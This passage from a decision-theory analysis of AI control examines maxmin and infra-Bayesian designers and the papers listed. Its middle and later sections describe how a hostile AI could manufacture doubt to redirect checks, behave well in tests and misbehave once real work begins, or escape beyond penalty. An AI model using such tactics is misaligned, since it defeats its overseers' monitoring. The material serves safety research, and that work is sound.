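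A different reason to plan for deviations is that the designer may be wrong about what the AI wants. COBRA, quantal response and MATCH all use the AI's payoffs, but some depend on them more than others. In the two-task example, the designer believes that the AI gains 2 from unreviewed sabotage of A. Under the leader-follower protocol, the AI switches to A if the true gain is above about 2.13. Under MATCH with β = 1, it switches only if the true gain is above 8, four times the designer's estimate. If the estimate is right, this margin raises the designer's loss from 0.84 to 2.

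## How cautious decision rules can be manipulated

The guarantees of cautious rules apply to a single choice made with fixed information. But designers choose repeatedly as they learn more about an AI, and someone who influences what they learn, or when, can exploit their caution.

### Reversals after new information

A bettor who uses maxmin expected utility values a $100 bet on black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn at about $67, since 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. The same bettor values a bet on red or yellow at only $33, since those 60 balls might all be black.

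Somebody now draws a ball and truthfully tells the bettor that it isn't yellow. The bettor updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red is now 1/3 if the urn has 60 black balls and 1 if it has none, so the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The bet on black or yellow now pays only if the ball is black, so it is worth nothing by this rule, while the bet on red or yellow pays only if the ball is red and is worth $33. The bettor's preference has reversed, although both bets would have paid the same if the ball had been yellow.

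A trader who knows no more about the urn than the bettor can profit from this whatever colour is drawn. The bettor starts with the bet on red or yellow. The trader offers to swap it for a bet on black or yellow for $30, and the bettor accepts, since the new bet is worth $33 more. If the ball isn't yellow, the trader offers to swap back for another $30, and the bettor accepts again. The bettor now has the original bet and is $60 poorer. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay $100, so the bettor has lost $30 by swapping.

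The same could happen to a designer. Suppose a third of AIs of a certain kind have fault R, and the rest have fault B or fault Y in unknown proportions. One monitoring contract covers B and Y, and another covers R and Y. A designer who uses maxmin expected utility would pay extra for the contract that covers B and Y, then pay again to switch to the other after being told, even truthfully, that the AI doesn't have fault Y.

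Expected utility never leads to such a reversal because it obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the shared payoff on yellow can't affect the choice. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, explains that the principle goes together with two properties of choice over time. Consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency means that people carry out the plan they thought best at the start. Anyone who makes the typical choices in the urn problem violates the principle, and so has to give up some of one property or the other.

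### Refusing free information

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein concluded in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that people who understood these consequences should find the typical urn choices absurd. They considered several ways an ambiguity-averse person might cope and objected to each.

A bettor who plans ahead will foresee the second swap and refuse the first, which keeps the trader from making any money. But planning ahead can also lead the bettor to turn down free information. Suppose the bettor can bet now or wait to hear whether the ball is yellow. Betting now on black or yellow is worth $67. A bettor who waits expects to choose red if the ball isn't yellow, so waiting amounts to a bet on red or yellow, worth $33. The bettor would therefore bet now, and would even pay up to $33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. A designer who reasoned this way might cancel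 a cheap test of an AI for fear of how the results would change the protocol.

Siniscalchi replies that the bettor avoids the information in order to commit to a choice, not out of dislike for information itself. Waiting provides information, but it also leaves the choice to a later self with different preferences. If the bettor could commit in advance to a plan for each possible report, the information could never do harm, because one available plan would be to ignore it.

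He also points out that the information is useless in this example even to someone who can commit, because a bettor can combine either red or black with yellow without it. In his modified version, a bettor who doesn't wait can bet only on red and yellow together, or on black alone. One who waits can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and on either red or black if it isn't. The best plan is then to wait and bet on black unless the ball is yellow, which would be worth $67. But a bettor who can't commit will switch to red, so waiting is worth $33, the same as the best bet without waiting, and the information has no value.

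Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't accept that commitment should have any value here. They argue that a smoker who flushes away cigarettes is resisting a craving that thought can't remove, whereas people construct their decision rules and can change them if they dislike the results. Siniscalchi answers that his account already includes this. People should reconsider their preferences as often as they like, but if they still hold them afterwards, planning around them isn't irrational. For a designer, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument seems stronger to me, because a company adopts its decision rule on purpose. But a company can often commit where a lone bettor can't, by writing down before a test what it will do after each result.

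### Is a single prior any more rational?

Klaus Nehring concedes more to the critics in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). He agrees that theorists have not shown the typical choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he denies that the remedy is a single probability distribution. He starts from Bewley's model, in which some options can't be ranked. Before the draw, betting on black or yellow is better if the urn has more than 30 black balls, and betting on red or yellow is better if it has fewer, so the bettor ranks neither above the other. Learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't change this, so no preference reverses.

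The bettor still has to choose, and Nehring uses Pascal's wager to argue that the choice should not be arbitrary. If there is a god, a secular life is worth −10 and faith in the right god is worth 9. If there is no god, a secular life is worth 0 and faith is worth −1. With only one possible god, faith has the higher expected value if the god's existence is more than 5% likely. Now suppose there are m possible gods, and faith in the wrong one is worth −11. Someone with no reason to favour any of them might pick a faith at random, which is worth −11 + 20/m on average if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 possible gods, that is worse than −10, so a secular life beats a random faith whether or not there is a god.

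The drawback of this approach is that the choice depends on which other options are available. Nehring accepts this, and says the argument for a secular life doesn't apply to someone who can choose only one faith. A designer who followed Nehring would be safe from the trader with the urn, but as with minimax regret, a supplier could change the designer's choice by adding or withdrawing options the designer would never pick.

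Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend caution by criticising the alternative of picking a single probability. They imagine a government that must decide whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and the government would decide differently at 90% than at 20%. If it picked 90% to satisfy Savage's axioms, that would be a poor justification for war. It could instead keep to a default, such as peace, or plan for the worst case. Neither approach is perfectly rational, but Gilboa et al. think there may be no perfectly rational choice.

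Gilboa and colleagues argue more broadly that Savage's axioms require only consistency. Somebody who is certain that smoking is harmless, and stays certain whatever the evidence, violates none of them. Gilboa and colleagues think rational beliefs also need support from evidence, and they would sometimes sacrifice consistency when the two demands conflict. This is a good answer to the charge that ambiguity aversion is absurd, but it doesn't stop the trader from exploiting reversals, so a designer who accepts it still needs some protection against them.

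### Repairs and their costs

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's approach, which Siniscalchi describes as the most popular in applications, allows only sets of priors that can't produce a reversal. Each set must combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball isn't yellow. In the urn, the chance of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red among the other balls runs from 1/3 to 1. Combining these ranges gives red an overall chance between 1/9 and 1. A bet on black or yellow is then worth nothing to the bettor, while a bet on red or yellow is still worth $33, so the bettor prefers the bet on red or yellow both before and after the news.

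But to stay consistent, the bettor has to ignore the known fact that exactly a third of the balls are red. A bettor who keeps the 1/3 can meet the condition only with a single distribution, which removes the ambiguity. A designer who had measured a failure rate well would face the same dilemma. The set of distributions the condition requires also depends on the order in which information will arrive, which the designer may not know.

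Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating so that the original plan stands. After the news, the bettor discards the distributions that would make the plan look bad. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, with the stakes scaled up to $100, a bettor will win $100 for correctly guessing whether the ball is red or black, and can pay in advance for an extra $100 prize if it is yellow. If the extra prize costs $30, the best plan is to buy it and guess black. On hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the bettor discards every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. Black and red then both have a worst-case chance of 1/3, so the bettor has no reason to abandon the plan.

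If the extra prize costs $40, the bettor doesn't buy it, discards nothing and guesses red. So two bettors with the same evidence and the same remaining choice hold different beliefs because one bought something that can no longer pay. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi answers that the method's purpose is to keep to the plan, though he shares some of their misgivings. This is also a practical problem for a company, because a new manager who reads only the test results can't tell which beliefs the old plan requires.

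### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, preserves the plan by another route. It keeps all the distributions, but it also keeps a record of what the plan would have earned in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at λ times the expected value of f, plus b. The agent judges a plan by the hypothesis that values it least. After an observation, each hypothesis changes as follows:

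(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 in the cases that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and g is the plan's payoff in each case. The rule moves the expected payoff of the ruled-out cases into the offset, whereas ordinary updating discards those cases. Finally, it rescales the results.

Suppose the urn holds k black balls. The chance of drawing yellow was (60 − k)/90, and yellow would have paid $100 under either bet, so the offset is 100(60 − k)/90 dollars. A bet on black adds 100k/90 dollars, for a total of about $67 whatever k is. A bet on red adds about $33, so its total is only about $33 in the worst case, when k is 60. The bettor therefore stays with black, as planned, and the trader can't sell the second swap.

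The drawback is that a prize the bettor can no longer win still affects the choice. The $67 is an average over all draws, including yellow ones. If the urn has no black balls, a bettor who keeps to the plan loses every time the ball isn't yellow. A designer who makes the same kind of decision many times may accept this, but it is harder to accept after learning that one is in the bad case.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. They began by giving it a single hypothesis in four two-option games, where it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

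In their next test, one option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process chose the probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the option with the higher minimum, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. This comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the ranges would have made the same choice.

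Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, much as an AI's behaviour may depend on the designer's protocol. The agent can take both a clear box and a closed box, or only the closed one. The clear box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent found the best choice at every level of accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

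In the last and most informative test, one option paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world. The table gives results for agents that always chose the option they currently valued most. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best possible policy over a whole run.

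| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right probability, and far better than one with a badly wrong probability. In safe worlds, it had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding a trap that didn't exist. None of the four tests offered the agent a choice like the one in the urn, so these experiments don't test the mathematical argument that infra-Bayesian updating prevents reversals.

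### Manufactured ambiguity

So far the uncertainty has come from the urn, but economists have also studied people who create uncertainty because others dislike it. *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) shows that a seller who commits to a set of rules for a sale can earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer by hiding some of those rules.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how this can work. An item is worth 10 to half of all buyers and 4 to the rest, and the seller can't tell them apart. With open rules, the seller can earn 4 per buyer by charging 4 and selling to everyone, or an average of 5 by charging 10 and selling to half. Suppose the seller instead offers the item for 9.90 to buyers who say they value it highly, and doesn't reveal whether the others will get it for 4 or get nothing. A high-value buyer who guards against the worst case expects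 nothing from pretending, so admits the high value and gains 0.10. If the hidden rule is to sell at 4, the seller earns 6.95 per buyer on average.

A shrewd buyer might reply that the seller has no reason to turn down an offer of 4. The trick works only if the buyer can't rule out the unfavourable rule. In *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, Bose and Renou (2014) obtain a related result by making messages ambiguous. A planner who does this can achieve outcomes that people would otherwise undermine by misreporting what they know.

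Ambiguity sometimes helps the cautious side. According to *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information*, ambiguous reviews can make a buyer less willing to pay, and a seller who expects this may cut the price. The seller then earns less than with any unambiguous reviews. Whether caution helps or hurts depends on whether the other side has to respond by offering better terms or can respond by taking more.

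An untrusted AI could be in the seller's position if the designer's uncertainty depended partly on what the AI did. In the three-option example, a designer who uses maxmin expected utility switches from light to close checks once the highest possible probability of an optimal hostile AI passes 21.8%. An AI could cause that switch by making its work look doubtful enough. If the AI were aligned, the designer's payoff would fall from 100 to 40. The AI would only have to stop the designer from ruling out a probability above 21.8%, because the rule doesn't use the designer's best estimate.

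A hostile AI might want to raise doubts about one task because extra checks on that task leave fewer for another. In the two-task example, suppose the designer knows only an upper limit on the loss from sabotage of task A. If doubts about task A raise that limit from 10 to 20, maximin raises the probability of checking A from 71% to 83%. The AI's expected gain from sabotaging task B then rises from 5.71 to 6.67, and the designer's expected loss rises from 2.86 to 3.33.

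Maxmin designers are easier to alarm than to reassure, because one new possibility can widen the set of distributions they consider, while reassuring them requires ruling out the worst distribution in it. The smooth ambiguity model is less vulnerable because a far-fetched distribution with a low weight has little effect. A designer could also keep maxmin expected utility but decide in advance what evidence can widen the set, and rely where possible on evidence the AI can't influence. Ignoring every doubt that the AI's work raises would be a mistake, because some doubtful work is bad.

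### Cases missing from the set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the cases the designer included. In Aryal and colleagues' second test, the agent was guaranteed an average reward of 0.4 because the option it chose always had at least a 0.4 probability of giving a reward. If the true probability were 0.1, the agent would average 0.1 and keep choosing the same option, because in that test it did not use past results to predict future ones.

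Infra-Bayesianism requires weaker assumptions than ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent's usual guarantees require one of its hypotheses to describe the true world accurately. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use a range, such as 0.4 to 0.8, though the range must still contain the true value.

The loss from an omission can be large. Suppose the designer in the three-option example is sure that the probability of an optimal hostile AI is at most 30% and that the probability of a careless one is 8%. Close checks then have an expected payoff of at least 24.2, assuming they limit the loss from an optimal AI to 10. If such an AI could get past the checks and cause a loss of 200, the expected payoff at 30% would be −32.8, and it would be better to leave the AI unused.

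A capable hostile AI would also have reason to look for any case the designer overlooked. But if the designer adds every conceivable disaster to the set of cases the rule considers, the rule will justify almost no use of the AI.

A designer can at least check whether the results fit the assumed range of probabilities. If an option pays off at least 40% of the time, the chance of fewer than 25 successes in 100 independent rounds is less than one in a thousand, so a result that low is strong evidence that the range is wrong. This check works for frequent, small losses, but it doesn't help if the case the designer left out is a single irreversible loss, or if a hostile AI behaves as expected until the stakes are high.

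## How much influence to give an AI whose aims are unknown

A designer can also limit what the AI can influence, which caps the harm even if the designer has no idea how likely the AI is to be hostile. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how strict the limit should be when a designer uses an AI's advice to decide which patients to treat. In their model, the designer's only safeguard is choosing what to tell the AI about the patients.

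### The model

The designer values treating a patient who needs the treatment at 1, treating one who doesn't at −1, and leaving a patient untreated at 0. The treatment might be cardiac ablation, a procedure for irregular heartbeats. The designer knows from past records what share p of each group, such as patients under 40, needs the treatment, but the records don't show which patients these are.

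The designer can show the AI one more attribute of the patients, such as when their irregular heartbeats occur. The designer knows what share q of the group has the attribute, but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports two probabilities of needing treatment: a for patients with the attribute and b for those without it. The designer then treats everyone whose reported probability is at least 1/2.

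The AI is either aligned or hostile, and in both cases it knows the true probabilities. An aligned AI reports them. A hostile AI reports whatever makes the designer's payoff as low as possible, but to avoid detection its report has to agree with what the designer already knows:

q × a + (1 − q) × b = p

Let U(P, P*) be the designer's payoff when the AI reports P and the truth is P*. Then:

worst case = min over P* of [ min over P of U(P, P*) ]

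best case = max over P* of [ max over P of U(P, P*) ]

Both P and P* can be any probabilities that satisfy the constraint. In the worst case, therefore, the AI is hostile and the attribute also happens to be related to need in the way that lets the AI do the most harm. In the best case, the AI is aligned and that relationship happens to be favorable.

### When 40% of patients need treatment

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the designer reveals an attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly the ones who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them all and gets 0.4.

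In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI lies about it.

| | Patients with the attribute (40%) | Patients without it (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| True share who need treatment | 100% | 0% |
| Share according to the hostile AI | 0% | 67% |

The lie is consistent with the records, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

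The records limit how many patients the AI can get treated. To get a set of patients treated, it has to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and it can't claim that more than a share p of the whole group needs it. So it can get at most a share 2p of the group treated, which is 80% here.

### Singling out a few patients

This limit is much more useful in a group where few patients need treatment. Suppose 25% of patients need it, and the designer reveals an attribute that only 1% of patients have. To get the other 99% treated, the AI would have to claim that at least 49.5% of all patients need treatment, which the designer knows is false. The AI can therefore get only the 1% treated, so it can mistreat at most 1% of patients. But an aligned AI can also help at most 1%, so at least 24 of every 25 patients who need treatment don't get it.

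The designer can also reveal several rare attributes, and the cap is then the total share of patients they single out. A complete medical record would remove this protection because the AI could use it to tell almost every patient apart. If 25% of patients need treatment, a hostile AI with complete records could pick out 50% of patients, none of whom need treatment, claim that half of them do, and reduce the designer's payoff to −0.5. Revealing only an attribute that singles out 25% of patients would give a worst case of −0.25 and the same best case, 0.25, so telling the AI more than it needs can double the possible harm without adding any possible benefit.

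### Trust, distrust and hedging

Each choice of attribute gives the designer a worst case and a best case. The efficient frontier consists of the worst-case and best-case pairs for which no other choice improves one value without lowering the other. The designer may also pick between attributes at random, which adds the straight lines between these points. When 40% of patients need treatment, the frontier has three corners. The last column gives each corner's Hurwicz score, with weight α on the worst case.

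| Corner | Share of patients singled out | Worst case | Best case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4α |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 − α |

Below 20%, the remaining patients make up more than 80% of the group, so the AI can't get them treated. At exactly 20%, the AI can get them treated by claiming that half of them need treatment, and the worst case drops suddenly from −0.2 to −0.4. The hedge point is therefore just below 20%.

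An attribute that singles out 30% of patients has a best case of 0.3 and a worst case of −0.5. (Fudenberg and Liang's discussion implies −0.7, but the formula in their appendix gives −0.5, because only 60% of patients don't need treatment.) Tossing a coin between the hedge and trust points gives the same best case and a better worst case, −0.4, so the designer should never single out 30%.

According to the scores, the designer should choose trust if α is below 1/3, hedge if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust if it is above 1/2.

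### Why the switch comes at one half

In a group where less than a third of patients need treatment, there is no hedge point. If the designer singles out a share q no larger than p, the rest of the group is more than two-thirds of it, while the AI can get at most 2p treated, which is less than two-thirds. The AI can therefore influence only the patients who have the attribute. In the best case they all need treatment, in the worst case none do, and the score is

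α × (−q) + (1 − α) × q = (1 − 2α)q

If α is below 1/2, the score rises with q, so the designer raises q to p. Going further doesn't help, because there are no more patients who need treatment. If α is above 1/2, the score falls with q, so the designer reveals nothing. At exactly 1/2, every q up to p is equally good. This agrees with Fudenberg and Liang's result, and the same switch applies to groups where more than two-thirds need treatment.

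The threshold is one half because the stakes are equal. If the penalty for mistreating a patient were 9 instead of 1, the score would be (1 − α)q − 9αq, and the designer would stop telling the AI anything once α passed 0.1.

A pure maximin designer, with α = 1, always tells the AI nothing. A hostile AI can report that the attribute makes no difference, which leaves the designer relying on the records alone. Revealing an attribute therefore can't improve the worst case, and it gives the AI a chance to make it worse. The designer treats everyone in groups where at least half the patients need treatment, and nobody in the other groups. Even a designer with α = 0.51 does the same, so in this model a designer can be as restrictive as maximin while being much less pessimistic.

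### Withdrawing trust group by group

Each group in which between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment has its own hedge point, and the designer moves to it at a different value of α for each group. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a hospital has two such groups, in which 65% and 52% of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone in both groups, so a designer who hedges exempts only a few patients based on the AI's report.

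| Share who need treatment | Trust (worst, best) | Hedge (worst, best) | Distrust | Trust to hedge at | Hedge to distrust at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.35, 0.65 | 0, 0.60 | 0.30 | α = 0.125 | α = 0.5 |
| 52% | −0.48, 0.52 | 0, 0.08 | 0.04 | α = 0.478 | α = 0.5 |

In the 65% group, hedging improves the worst case by 0.35 and lowers the best case by only 0.05, so even a fairly optimistic designer hedges. In the 52% group, it improves the worst case by 0.48 but lowers the best case by 0.44. The records in this group are such a poor guide to who needs treatment that the designer must limit the AI to about 4% of patients to contain the harm from its lies. Once α passes 1/2, the designer stops relying on the AI in every group at once.

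### How much depends on the extreme assumptions

A hostile AI in this model wants exactly the opposite of what the designer wants, and one with other aims would often do less harm. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, an attribute singles out 10% of all patients, and the AI only wants as many procedures as possible. It will always report that the patients with the attribute need treatment. The designer then loses 0.1 if none of them do, loses 0.05 if the attribute is unrelated to need, and gains 0.1 if they all do. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work and note that their argument for using a single yes-or-no attribute fails if the AI may be partly aligned.

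Assuming that the AI knows the truth makes an aligned AI more useful and a hostile one more dangerous, so the assumption is not purely pessimistic. If the AI knew nothing about the attribute, an aligned one could add nothing, but a hostile one could still claim that the 10% need treatment, which would leave the designer 0.05 worse off if the attribute were unrelated to need. So the case for showing AIs the attribute is weaker if they know less than the model assumes.

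The weight α also covers two separate doubts, about the AI and about luck. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang give bad luck its own weight, β. In a low-risk group, an aligned AI with a useless attribute yields 0. So does a hostile AI with a perfectly good one, because the most harm it can do is to call the attribute useless. Only the other two combinations matter, and the score becomes

(1 − α)(1 − β)q − αβq = (1 − α − β)q

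The designer now reveals the attribute only if α is below 1 − β. For example, a designer who puts a weight of 0.8 on the attribute turning out badly should withhold it if the weight on a hostile AI is above 0.2.

Finally, the model covers a single decision. In practice, a designer could treat a few patients first and see whether they benefit. A hostile AI has to claim that at least half of the patients it wants treated need it, and if that were true, the chance that ten in a row wouldn't benefit would be less than one in a thousand. The designer could stop after those ten instead of mistreating 1% of a large population. This works only if results appear quickly and the AI doesn't wait until the stakes are higher to lie.

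### Better safeguards than withholding data

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer fix the share of each group to be treated, while the AI chooses the patients. If 40% need treatment and the designer treats exactly 40%, a hostile AI can no longer get 60% treated. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the best case stays at 0.4. With no other safeguard, the hedge point disappears and the switch from trust to distrust comes at α = 1/2 in every group. A fixed rate is also practical because a hospital can count the patients it treats even if nobody can check why the AI chose them.

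The designer can also give the AI data that are more informative in one direction than in the other. Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment and α is 5/8. With unrestricted data, treating 4/9 of the group scores −1/9, so the designer would do better to shut the AI out. Now suppose the AI's data could show that a patient is certain to benefit, but could never put anyone's chance below 1/3. The designer treats one patient in six. An aligned AI picks patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile AI picks patients with a 1/3 chance, who cost the designer 1/3 each on average, for a payoff of −1/18. The score is

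3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36

This designer uses the AI despite putting more weight on the worst case than on the best.

The designer stops relying on the AI once the probability that it is hostile, α, passes a cutoff that depends on the group. The designer can raise the minimum chance of benefit towards the group's average, but not above it. In a group where 10% benefit, the designer therefore loses at least 0.8 on average from a patient chosen by a hostile AI, and can gain 1 from a patient chosen by an aligned AI. Relying on the AI is worthwhile only if 1 − α is greater than 0.8α, or α is below about 0.56. The same calculation gives the cutoffs for the other two groups in Fudenberg and Liang's example, and the three cutoffs fall in the order that the paper proves.

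| Age group | Share who benefit | The AI loses its influence at |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | 10% | α = 0.56 |
| 40 to 75 | 70% | α = 0.71 |
| 18 to 39 | 44% | α = 0.90 |

The AI keeps its influence longest where the records are least conclusive, because choosing the wrong patient does the least harm there. A maximin designer still gives the AI uninformative data in every group.

The weak point is the assumption that the designer knows how informative the data could be without knowing what they show. This may be reasonable for a familiar test that doctors know can confirm a need for treatment but never rule it out. It is harder to defend when a capable AI might find patterns in the data that nobody has noticed.

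### Delegating to a partly misaligned agent

People often leave decisions to somebody whose aims differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this makes sense. It weighs how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the decisions it is in a position to make.

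In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She expects 2, so she opens it. Bob can first look in another box, which rules out one of the three values. If he shared her values, she would get 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But Bob values every prize either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he values them 4 more, he always opens the box, and Alice gets 2 on average. If he values them 3 less, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, and she gets 1.83 on average. Letting Bob decide therefore gives her an average of 1.92, which is less than the 2 she expects from opening the box herself, so she should decide for herself.

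Such a result can reverse if Bob can reach options that Alice can't. In another example, Alice might face any of three boxes, and sensible choices would earn her 0.67 on average. Bob might face any of five, including two good ones that Alice can't reach, and the same choices would earn 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps 1 for himself, because she would still get 0.9.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if, whatever the agent's beliefs and values turn out to be, the principal would share the agent's preferences on learning them. Much less alignment is enough to justify handing over a limited range of decisions. That supports giving an AI particular tasks instead of general authority, but calculating which decisions to hand over requires probabilities for what the AI wants. A designer who has none would need to combine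 the calculation with one of the cautious rules.

### Testing an AI that cannot tell tests from real tasks

A designer can try to find out whether an AI is hostile, instead of limiting what it can influence. A hostile AI would behave well in any test it recognised, so *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers an AI that can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember earlier ones.

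If the designer uses the AI, a good action is worth G to the designer and a bad one costs 1. A misaligned AI gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Nobody gains or loses anything from the tests themselves, or if the designer decides not to use the AI. The designer runs N tests and uses the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. Because every occasion looks the same to the AI, it behaves well with the same probability γ each time, and its expected payoff is

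γ^N × [ (1 − γ)R − γ ]

If it never behaves well, it never gets real work, and if it always does, it gains nothing from that work. Its best choice is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1, a misaligned AI passes a single test 25% of the time and ten tests 0.04% of the time. An AI with more to gain is more patient, so with R = 9 it passes ten tests 13% of the time, and the designer needs about 50 tests to reduce that rate to 0.2%.

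Even so, a maximin designer would never accept the AI on the basis of these tests. With R = 1, G = 0.5 and ten tests, the expected loss from a misaligned AI is about 0.0001, which is still worse than 0.

Models can often detect tests, but Chen and colleagues prove that the approach can still work when the AI receives clues about whether a task is real. If every clue it could receive during real work also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test, then with enough tests the designer will almost certainly catch a misaligned AI. The approach can therefore work even if the AI often suspects a test. It can fail when the designer can't imitate a real situation, such as access to a power grid, because an AI that recognised the situation would know it wasn't being tested and could safely misbehave.

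If R is greater than 1/G, a designer may even profit from using a misaligned AI. With R = 9 and G = 1, the AI is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time to get real work, and the designer gains on average if it behaves well more than half the time. The designer can announce that the AI will get real work if it behaves well in slightly less than 90% of a large number of tests. But this requires a binding commitment. Without one, the designer can still screen out misaligned AIs, but can't do better than using only the aligned ones.

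Commitment matters even more if the AI remembers its earlier tasks. A designer can prevent such an AI from knowing when testing will end by choosing the number of tests at random, but must then be willing to use the AI after very few tests, or none, if that number is drawn. A designer who can back out when the number is low gains nothing from testing. A misaligned AI will behave well until the last point at which the designer might give it real work, and then misbehave, so a good record before then is no evidence that the AI is aligned.

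## How often to check the AI's work

Tests like these end when the AI gets real work, but a designer can keep checking that work for as long as the AI is in use. Checking all of it is usually impractical, since a careful check can take as long as the task itself. How much the designer needs to check depends on what they assume about the AI. Checks can deter an AI that weighs what it would gain from misbehaving against what it would lose if caught. If the AI will do harm regardless of the consequences, checks can only stop the attempts they detect.

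### Deterrence and interception

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described criminals as weighing the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*.

Suppose an AI gains 1 by misbehaving on a task and loses 5 if it is caught. If the designer audits a randomly chosen fraction *a* of the tasks, the AI's expected loss from misbehaving on a task is 5*a*. It therefore behaves well on every task if *a* is above 20% and misbehaves on every task if *a* is below 20%. If the AI instead does harm regardless of the audits, auditing a fraction *a* of its tasks stops the same fraction of the harm, so each additional audit stops as much harm as the one before, whether *a* is above or below 20%.

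To intercept harm, the designer has to audit the work before anyone uses it. An audit meant to deter the AI can happen a month after the work goes into use, as long as the AI still has something to lose by then, such as future work or goals that retraining might change. Deterrence fails against a single act that would put the AI beyond the designer's reach, because no penalty could follow.

The designer may not know whether audits can deter the AI. Suppose that with probability w it sabotages every task regardless, and that otherwise an audit rate above 20% deters it. An audit costs 1, and undetected sabotage of a task costs 10. Auditing just over 20% of tasks then costs about 0.2 + 8w per task, because about four-fifths of any sabotage goes undetected, while auditing every task costs 1. Rates in between are never best, so the designer should audit just over 20% of tasks if w is below 10%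 and all of them if w is higher.

A designer may also have too few reviewers to deter sabotage everywhere. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who can audit only one of several targets, and adds a dummy target with no payoffs to represent the choice not to attack. In the two-task example, the AI lost nothing when caught, so it always sabotaged something. If it lost more than 4 when caught, a reviewer could make leaving both tasks alone its best response by checking task A a third of the time.

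### The paradox of penalties

The person or program that carries out the audits has incentives too. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and have used such games to study arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, one AI, the solver, does a task, and another, the auditor, decides whether to audit it. The solver gets a reward, or a lower payoff if an audit finds misbehaviour. It also gets an extra gain whenever it misbehaves, even if it is caught. The auditor gets a reward for each catch, loses some of its payoff with every audit, and loses more if the audited work turns out to be good.

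If the solver always behaves well, the auditor does best to stop auditing, and then the solver does best to misbehave. That gives the auditor a reason to start again, which makes the solver behave well. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good work − payoff when caught)

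rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + extra cost of auditing good work)

If the solver gains 1 by misbehaving undetected, and the gap between its reward and its payoff when caught is 5, the audit rate is 20%. Suppose the auditor gets 4 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 1 if the audited work was good. The solver then behaves well (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 60% of the time.

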